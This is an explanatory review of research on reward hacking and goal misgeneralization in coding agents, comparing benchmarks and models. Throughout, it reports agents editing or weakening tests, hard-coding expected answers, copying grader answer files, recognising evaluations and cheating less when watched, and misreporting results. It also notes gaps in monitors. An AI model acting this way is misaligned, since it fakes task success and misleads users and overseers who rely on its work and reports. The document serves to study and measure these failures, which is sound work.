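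*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two was the goal.

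Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model's role was to ask for their values and then compute the answer. When a user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

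An "objective" here describes a model's behaviour, and the model need not represent a goal internally. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it is capable of the intended task in a new situation but acts in a way that accomplishes a different task instead. They count a model as capable if a better prompt or a little extra training would quickly make it do the task well. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random accomplishes no other task, so its failure counts as a lack of ability.

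Reward hacking means getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping types. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, as when tests check too little. In the other, the rule may be reasonable but the setup offers a way around it, as when an agent can open the file of expected answers. Both types depend on a fault in the scoring or the setup. The coin agent was not reward hacking, because it had no such fault to exploit and lost reward by running past the coin.

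Chen and colleagues defined intent misalignment in an appendix to their 2021 paper on Codex. A model is misaligned in this sense if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when users want A and when they want B. A might be correct code and B buggy code. The definition doesn't refer to scores or new situations, so a single program can show all three failures.

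An honest bug is a failed attempt at the intended task, caused by chance or a lack of skill. Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment does not fully exclude such bugs. A model that writes a correct program 95 times out of 100 is clearly capable of it, so its five failures could count as misalignment even if they were random. A pattern of mistakes is better evidence of misalignment than a single wrong program, especially if mistakes become more frequent after a change that should not affect the task.

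### Five cases

Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. In the modern calendar, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The visible tests check 2000 and 2024, which are leap years, and 2023, which is not. All three programs below pass these tests, but they give different answers for other years. The symbol `%` gives the remainder after division.

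| Case | What the function returns | 1900 | 2028 | 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 40 == 0)` | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Solution fitted to the visible tests | `year % 4 == 0` | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Hard-coded answer | `year in (2000, 2024)` | Right | Wrong | Right |

The program mistakenly uses 40 instead of 400. It still includes the exception for century years, which none of the visible tests require, so it looks like a genuine attempt to solve the task, with a bug.

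The fitted solution is harder to judge, because many people believe that every fourth year is a leap year and a programmer could write this function in good faith. But if the model can state the full rule when asked, and its reasoning shows that it dropped the exception because the tests passed without it, this is reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this behaviour "visible-test overfitting" and gives an example from Carbon, a PHP library for dates, in which an agent explicitly wrote a condition to fit the setup of a visible test.

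The hard-coded answer is a clear case, because nobody who understood the request would think that only two years qualify. It is reward hacking, and also intent misalignment if the model can write the real rule. The hard-coded answer gets two of the three other years right, while the fitted solution gets only one, so a program's score on held-out tests is a poor guide to which kind of failure produced the program.

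Suppose a project has a visible test that checks whether 1900 is a leap year. The agent writes `year % 4 == 0`, which wrongly counts 1900 as one. When the test fails, the agent changes the expected answer. This is reward hacking because the score improves while the program stays wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent is reward hacking if it edits a test but also writes a correct program. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the tests as reward hacking, whatever the outcome, but does not count reading them. Under a definition that requires the agent to fail at the intended task, an edit alongside a correct program breaks a rule but is not reward hacking. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, counts weakening an existing test as reward hacking, but only notes it when an agent writes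 a new test that cannot fail. Two studies could therefore report different rates of reward hacking for the same runs.

Finally, the request may be ambiguous. A historian might want the function for British records from 1700, when Britain still used the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year was a leap year without exception. For those records, `year % 4 == 0` is correct. But if the historian asks only for a "leap year" function, nothing in the request indicates the Julian calendar, and a program for the modern calendar is neither buggy nor a sign of misalignment.

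Users also want several things at once, such as code that is correct, short and easy to read. A commenter on Beth Barnes's *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021) objected that failing on one of these shows misalignment only if the model could have done better on the combination. Barnes agreed that the definition implicitly holds everything else equal, but did not expect this to change many conclusions about the models of the time. The commenter also doubted that outsiders can establish what a model is capable of, because a model may solve a hard problem without solving the easier problem that seems to be part of it.

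### From single answers to coherent behaviour

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the part of Open Philanthropy's call that deals with measuring risks. He asked for ways to measure failures that could get worse as models improve, including competent misgeneralization, intent misalignment and reward hacking, which he called "objective hacking".

Steinhardt acknowledged that larger models generally did better on shifted data, which matched the pattern Miller and colleagues had found in image classifiers. Training on large amounts of general data often closed much of the gap in performance between familiar and shifted data.

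He gave several reasons not to rely on this pattern. It may hold only when the training data already covers the kind of change the model later encounters, and early studies had found that larger models did worse on some shifts. Most of the benchmarks also scored individual classifications, whereas he expected the largest risks to come from complex, coherent behaviour.

An agent with the wrong objective can pursue it competently through a long series of moves, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photograph makes one mistake. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though doing nothing would have left its score near zero.

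The call invited tests of robustness on tasks that produce coherent behaviour, such as text and image generation, game-like environments and robotics. It cited the Codex results when discussing intent misalignment, but did not name code as the place to study competent misgeneralization. The case for using code depends on four further premises.

### The argument for studying code

A wrong label reveals little about what a classifier was tracking, and Langosco and colleagues note that failures of ability and failures of aim are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. A program is easier to diagnose because a tester can run it on any input. For example, running the leap-year check `year % 4 == 0` on the years 1 to 3000 shows that it is wrong only in century years, which reveals the rule it follows.

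A test gives the same result no matter who runs it, but it only covers the inputs somebody chose, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can test.

**Many different programs pass.** Suppose a safe should open when at least two of its three keys are turned. Each key is either turned (1) or not (0), which gives eight combinations, and a program must answer "open" or "shut" for each. There are therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible behaviours. Five tests check that the safe stays shut for 000, 001 and 010 and opens for 011 and 111. The other three combinations can have any answer, so 2³, or eight, behaviours pass. Five of them follow a sensible-looking rule:

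| The safe opens with | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two keys (intended) | Shut | Open | Open |
| The second and third keys | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| The second key and either other | Shut | Shut | Open |
| The third key and either other | Shut | Open | Shut |
| The first key alone, or the other two together | Open | Open | Open |

The remaining three behaviours are odder, since they open the safe with just the first key but can shut it again when someone turns a second key. Only one of the eight behaviours is what the user wanted, and the last rule in the table would let one person open the safe alone.

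In general, a yes-or-no function of n bits with t different inputs tested has

number of behaviours that pass = 2^(2ⁿ − t)

With ten-bit inputs and 1,000 tests, only 24 of the 1,024 possible inputs remain untested, but about 16.8 million different behaviours still pass every test. By comparison, a yes-or-no classifier can give only two answers to a single question.

How often a model will go wrong depends on how many of the plausible programs are wrong and which ones the model tends to choose. These counts don't measure that, because most of the 16.8 million behaviours are arbitrary and few programmers or models would ever write a program that produces them.

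**Skill helps a model write both kinds of program.** A more skilled model is better at working out the intended rule, but also at detecting that no test turns the first key alone. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that an agent that plans ahead and has the wrong goal can pursue it more competently as it gets better at predicting the results of its actions.

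Unintended solutions can require little skill. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on a program-repair method that searched through many possible edits for one that passed the tests. Most of its proposed repairs passed weak tests by deleting the functionality that had failed.

If the four premises hold, a rising test score alone does not show that models are getting better at doing what users want. The premises also do not imply that models are getting worse, because greater skill may help them write intended programs more than unintended ones.

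### Better understanding and better tests

More capable models may be better at inferring what users mean. A strong model would probably realize that the three-key safe is supposed to require two people, even if the tests never check this. For ordinary requests, this seems a good reason to expect models to improve with scale.

However, a model can understand a request and still not act on it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes systems that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted a task's setup. When asked, the same systems disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want this, so a better grasp of the user's intent would not have been enough to prevent it.

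Performance can also improve over several model sizes and then get worse at larger ones. McKenzie and colleagues call this "inverted-U" scaling and observed it on a task where the model had to ignore a new instruction hidden in its input.

Another objection is that better tests can rule out the unintended programs. In the safe example, three more tests would leave only the intended behaviour, and one test for the year 1900 would reject `year % 4 == 0`. Tests don't have to cover every input if they target the likely shortcuts. Similarly, the coin agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

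This objection is strong where testers can predict the shortcuts and weaker where they can't. Extra tests offer no protection against an agent that can edit them. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs that differ from the one the tester had in mind.

### Buggy examples and model size in Codex

An early experiment in the Codex appendix tested how misalignment changes with model size. Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, using bugs such as a loop that stops one step too early. They tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 problems. Before each problem, the prompt contained three other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included a comment with the instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

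Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, so an ordinary prompt did not bring out its full ability.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned with its users' intent. The results with correct examples showed that it could write better code, and the instruction clearly stated what the user wanted. The definition of misalignment also requires that the model can tell when a user wants correct code. They did not test this, but assumed that they could easily train Codex to recognize such an instruction.

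A likely explanation is that Codex had learned to continue code in line with its training data, where buggy code is often followed by more buggy code. Larger models may be better at detecting this pattern. When researchers swapped the names of Python functions, larger text models seemed to give the prompt too little weight. With buggy prompts, the larger Codex models may instead have matched the prompt too closely.

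The buggy examples might also have confused the models, which would make the failure one of robustness rather than alignment. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the bugs were of common kinds and Codex was trained on plenty of poor code from GitHub.

The widening gap is also weaker evidence than it seems. McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger models still wrote more correct programs in absolute terms. The gap is an absolute drop, which can grow with model size even when the relative drop does not.

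The result is also from 2021, when Codex had learned mainly to continue existing code. Developers now train coding models further to follow instructions, so the trend may not hold for current models.

### Accepted fixes that fail stronger tests

Wrong programs can pass the tests in real projects too. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the tests of two SWE-bench subsets, Lite and Verified. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, then ran them on the project's own fix and on coding agents' fixes that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault.

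On the 36 tasks found to have inadequate tests, 28.4% of the accepted fixes in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both of the function's inputs. An agent's fix passed that test but crashed when only one input had missing values.

*UTBoost* reports 345 wrongly accepted fixes. Some passed because the software that reads the test results misread test names and so missed failures, not because the tests were weak. In Verified, this problem affected 79 fixes, compared with 92 that the new tests exposed.

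A later project searched more aggressively. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages:

1. A language model wrote tests for the code that the project's own fix affected, including lines that earlier tests had never run.
2. A model wrote plausible but wrong fixes. When one passed all the tests so far, the system generated a new test to reject it.

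The researchers then retested 11,041 accepted fixes from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), affecting 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. The tests from *UTBoost* had rejected only 105 of the same fixes, so the number of wrong programs found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

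Some of the rejected fixes may still be acceptable. The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the project's own fix. The 19.8% figure includes these tasks, with their tests corrected. Excluding them lowers the figure to 15.2%.

In other cases, whether a fix is wrong depends on what the request implies. In a Django task, the agent had to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, and 25 fixes failed when the password was a number. *SWE-ABS* counts them as wrong, but its summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer might have handled numeric passwords anyway, although this requirement resembles the unstated ones that Ding found in other tests.

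*SWE-ABS* also tested models in a common scaffold that gives them only a command line. The relative drops below follow from its scores.

| Model | Original tests | Stronger tests | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 points | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 15.0 points | 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 16.4 points | 25.2% |
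| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 19.0 points | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 44.6% | 15.2 points | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 12.0 points | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 12.8 points | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% | 18.8% | 5.8 points | 23.6% |

The strongest models lost a modestly smaller share of their success than most of the others. GPT-5 nano lost a larger share than GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lost almost the same share. Weaker models solve fewer and probably easier tasks, so these percentages cover different sets of problems. They give no evidence that more capable models produce a larger share of wrongly accepted fixes, but even the best models had more than a fifth of their accepted fixes rejected.

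The original tests were no better on harder tasks. The stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which is more difficult for current agents, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers examined 100 of the rejected fixes by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to handling the main case but missing others. The rest mostly had smaller errors, such as using the wrong type of data. *SWE-ABS* suggests that agents produce such shallow fixes because their training rewards them for passing tests.

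The rejected fixes do not show that the agent aimed only to pass the tests, because ordinary mistakes would look much the same. SWE-bench also keeps its grading tests hidden, so an agent cannot easily fit its program to them. A more direct check would be to tell the agent about the missing case, such as a numeric password, and let it try again. If it still failed, it probably lacked the skill. Success would show that it had the skill, but it might have overlooked the case the first time. Showing that it had aimed only to pass the tests would take further evidence, such as written reasoning in which it noticed the case and left it out.

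## Measuring reward hacking in coding agents of different capability

The stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified exposed many wrong fixes, but they couldn't show whether an agent had made a mistake or had only tried to pass the tests. To measure reward hacking, researchers need tasks that distinguish the two. Some give agents tests that contradict the request. Others leave a shortcut in the agent's workspace and record whether it takes the shortcut, or compare its scores on visible and held-out tests. These methods have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

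### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks so that the tests contradict the task's description. Suppose the task is to double a number, and a test expects 4 for the input 2. The "one-off" version changes the expected output to 5, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 5 for the same input. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so an honest agent should fail. An agent's cheating rate is the share of these altered tasks that it passes.

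The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and after each attempt they saw which tests had failed. They were instructed not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still passed 54.0% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones. On one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which need only a single function, it passed 2.9%.

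Models that did better on the original SWE-bench tasks generally cheated more on the altered ones. The Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's newer models improved less on its older ones.

The figures for conflicting tasks are more reliable than those for one-off tasks. A language model wrote the altered tests, and for SWE-bench the researchers checked that the project's own fix failed them. This check shows that the new expected value differs from the one the project chose, but not that it contradicts the task description. If the description leaves a detail open, as in the tasks with hidden requirements that Ding found, an agent that follows the altered test may have done nothing wrong. Conflicting tests avoid this problem because no ordinary function can return two different answers to the same input.

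The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as writing programs that recognize a test's input or interfere with the comparison of expected and actual answers. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Opus 4.1 but did not block other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

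Small changes to the instructions had large effects on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues replaced loose instructions with strict ones, the cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3. The loosest version told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating under it resulted from contradictory instructions. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict instructions helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

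Many agents may have cheated because they had no other way to finish. In the main experiment, an agent that reported a flawed test still had to continue for a fixed number of turns. When agents could end the task by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

### Shortcuts that leave a trace

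Real tasks usually have an honest solution, and the agent can choose between it and a shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and a folder containing the visible tests and the script that runs them. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program or change the test files. The researchers used held-out tests, automatic checks for edited test files and language-model judges to detect cheating, and a person reviewed the suspicious cases.

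On the 145 problems with clear descriptions and fair tests, outright cheating was rare. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers in 2.1% of its programs and Codex with GPT-5 in 0.7%. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro hard-coded none but altered a test file once. Another 20.7% of Claude's programs were "heuristic solutions", which handle many inputs but don't solve the general problem. One such program might solve small cases by trying every possibility and return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these programs misaligned but do not count them as reward hacking, since they may be the agent's best effort. Counting them would raise Claude's rate from about 2% to about 23%.

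On nine other problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. The sample is tiny, but the increase in hard-coding fits the results of *ImpossibleBench*, where programs also could not pass without cheating.

Longer tasks give agents more chances to take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, with instructions that never mention cheating. In one log-searching task, an honest agent needs about eight steps to find the right records, but an o3 agent finished in two by finding a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copying them. The software logs every file that an agent reads or changes, and fixed rules flag suspicious actions. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs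 by hand and agreed with the rules on 94% of them.

The table shows eight of the models. The hard versions of the tasks have the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly, for example because they have more data or tighter time limits.

| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
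| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Capability predicts exploit rates poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard versions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between share of tasks solved and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The share of tasks solved is also an imperfect measure of skill, because a copied answer counts as correct.

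Every model took shortcuts more often on the hard tasks. The rate also rose when Thaman linked tasks into longer sequences, and it jumped sharply at the fifth step. This is the first step the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its honest work will pass.

Models whose reasoning was visible explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that relied on such statements would miss the rest. Language models that judge an agent's work can catch cheating without them, but they do worse on large projects. Zhong and colleagues found that such judges detected 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

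### Telling agents not to cheat

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether instructions prevent cheating in newer agents. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests to 89 command-line tasks, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files, so the researchers didn't need a judge to identify cheating. The measured cheating rates are a lower bound, because an agent might cheat in some other way.

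Each agent attempted every task with no warning and with four different warnings. The table shows how often it opened the files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
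| Do not open solutions or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved how often four of the agents opened the files, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated the behaviour. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, since a developer who knew about a particular leak would close it. Under that warning, the four agents still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs.

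Gemini opened the files more often after the general warning, but the increase could be due to chance because each condition had fewer than 90 runs. In one run, it reasoned that using the reference solution was valid problem-solving rather than an exploit. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the strictest instruction, which banned reading the files, still allowed it to run them.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for, so an agent might reasonably think it could use them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Reading the solution still ruins the test as a measure of skill, but a user who is told about it can decide whether to accept the result.

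### The gap between visible and held-out tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking without having to identify individual acts of cheating. They asked agents to build 30 programs, each from a written specification. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification says that the features must work together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The measure is

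gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Almost every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Large gaps between the two scores were more common in longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

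More capable models had smaller gaps on average. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is only loosely related to building large programs. Even Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points in one comparison.

One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out test scores came from deliberate cheating. A Codex agent asked to build a compiler wrote a program that stored the correct outputs for the visible tests and compiled nothing. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

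Such exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but not with the others. In one database, the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a second table, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates a "reward hacking gap" but do not consider this failure deliberate.

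*EvilGenie* also shows that a program can fail held-out tests for several reasons. On the clearly stated problems, nine programs from the three commercial agents passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Reviewers judged four of them honest attempts, three heuristic solutions and two hard-coded. Held-out tests can also miss cheating. At least two of Claude Code's three hard-coded programs failed the visible tests, so a search limited to programs that passed those tests would have missed them.

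More thorough visible tests do not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database task, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. If agents had failed only because no visible test rewarded them for connecting the features, the extra tests should have helped consistently. The mixed results suggest that some of the connections were too difficult for the agents.

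### A large gap without cheating

More capable models generally cheat more on *ImpossibleBench* but have smaller gaps on *SpecBench*. Both results can be true even though they seem contradictory, as an invented example shows.

Suppose each held-out test combines five features, which form ten pairs, and passes only if every pair works together. Agent A tries to do exactly what the user asked. Each of its features works alone, so it passes all the visible tests, but each pair has only a 95% chance of working together. If the pairs are independent, a held-out test passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Agent A therefore has a gap of about 40 points between its visible and held-out pass rates without any cheating.

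Agent B is more skilled, and its pairs work 99% of the time, so it passes about 90% (0.99¹⁰) of the held-out tests when it works honestly. But in one run out of ten, it stores the visible answers and passes no held-out tests.

| Agent | Runs with deliberate cheating | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| B | 10% | 100% | 81% | 19 points |

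Agent B's gap is less than half of Agent A's, although only B cheats. A smaller gap therefore shows that a model's programs meet more of the specification, which matters to users, but it does not show that the model is less willing to cheat.

On *ImpossibleBench*, skill can have the opposite effect and raise the measured cheating rate. An agent counts as cheating only if it gets past every test, including the ones the researchers left unchanged. On a SWE-bench task, the agent usually has to fix the real bug as well as get around the altered test, unless it disables the tests altogether. Suppose two agents each try to cheat on half of the tasks. If the weaker one succeeds in 40% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%, their measured cheating rates are 20% and 45%, even though they are equally willing to cheat.

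Both trends could therefore occur whether models' willingness to cheat rises, falls or stays the same as capability increases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides better evidence because its tasks can be solved honestly and its logs record the shortcut itself. Its results show no clear relationship between capability and taking shortcuts.

### Opportunity, training and scaffolds

Cheating rates depend far more on the opportunity to cheat than on any measured difference in capability, so a model's rate means little without a description of the test. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9% of another. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 on two older benchmarks as well as their own. They cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but on at most 2% of those in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the new benchmark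 and the least on *ImpossibleBench*.

Removing opportunities to cheat also reduces reward hacking. When Thaman restricted which files agents could reach, protected the grading code and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% versus 82.8%).

Models have more to gain from cheating on hard tasks, because a shortcut saves more effort. A more capable model finds more tasks in a fixed set easy, so it may cheat less on them without being more honest. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they improved, but cautioned that the cheating may have moved to problems harder than those in the benchmark. People tend to give stronger agents harder work, so users may not encounter less cheating even if the rate falls on old tasks.

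Differences in training could explain why equally capable models behave so differently. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of Thaman's tasks and V3 exploited 0.6%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of work. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

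Comparisons across models also suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 are similarly capable on Thaman's tasks but cheated at different rates, and the newer Claude models were more capable than Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less. Outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's training choices made the difference.

The scaffold, meaning the software around each agent, also matters, though the evidence for its effect is weaker. In *SpecBench*, the scaffold generates a series of programs and may choose one by its score on the visible tests. In the compiler run described above, the agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The scaffold's selection rule discarded it in favour of the fake compiler with the stored answers, which the model had also written.

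Changing the rule did not help all agents equally. A method that explores several branches gave Codex its best held-out score but gave the OpenCode scaffold its largest gap. More search didn't reliably narrow the gaps, and some of the worst grew. Feedback has a similar but smaller drawback on impossible tasks. Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

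In *SpecBench*, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 ran in their developers' own scaffolds, while the other models ran in OpenCode. Some of the apparent advantage of stronger models could therefore come from the difference in scaffolds. Zhao and colleagues found that the search method mattered less than the model's capability, but they did not test every model in every scaffold.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

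Two models with the same cheating rate can also differ in how predictable they are. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a way to measure this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to make different mistakes on different attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model with high bias seems to consistently pursue the wrong objective, while failures from variance are more like industrial accidents.

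The same calculation works for cheating. Score a run as 1 if the agent cheats and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it cheats on a particular task. Since the ideal score is 0,

bias² = p² and variance = p(1 − p)

which add up to p. Suppose one agent always cheats on half of its tasks and never on the rest. Its rate is 50%, and none of the error comes from variance. Another agent has a 50% chance of cheating on every task. Its rate is also 50%, but bias² and variance are both 0.25, so half of its error comes from variance. A developer could look for whatever triggers the first agent's cheating, whereas a single clean run of the second agent would say little about the next one.

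Researchers must run each task several times to tell these agents apart. Roth and colleagues ran each agent only once per task and instruction, so their rates can't be divided this way.

Consistent failure also doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong objective. An agent whose database features never work together has high bias, but it may just lack the skill to connect them.

*The Hot Mess of AI* builds on an earlier theory that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. In an artificial test environment, it found that variance increasingly dominated error as models grew. If coding agents followed this pattern, the failures of larger models would look less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the pattern concerns the share of error due to variance, so it doesn't show whether larger models fail less often. It is also weak evidence about cheating that is both deliberate and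 sporadic.

### Figures from developers and outside testers

*Reward Hacking* is a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. It gives results from Anthropic's own tests on impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the problems when it wasn't told not to and 20.0% when it was, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These were the lowest rates of any Anthropic model up to that point, which again conflicts with the idea that cheating rises with capability.

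On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model recognizes the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment with a planted shortcut and added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, whereas Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, chosen because the models cheated in it. Across a larger set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, but in some runs Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its program used.

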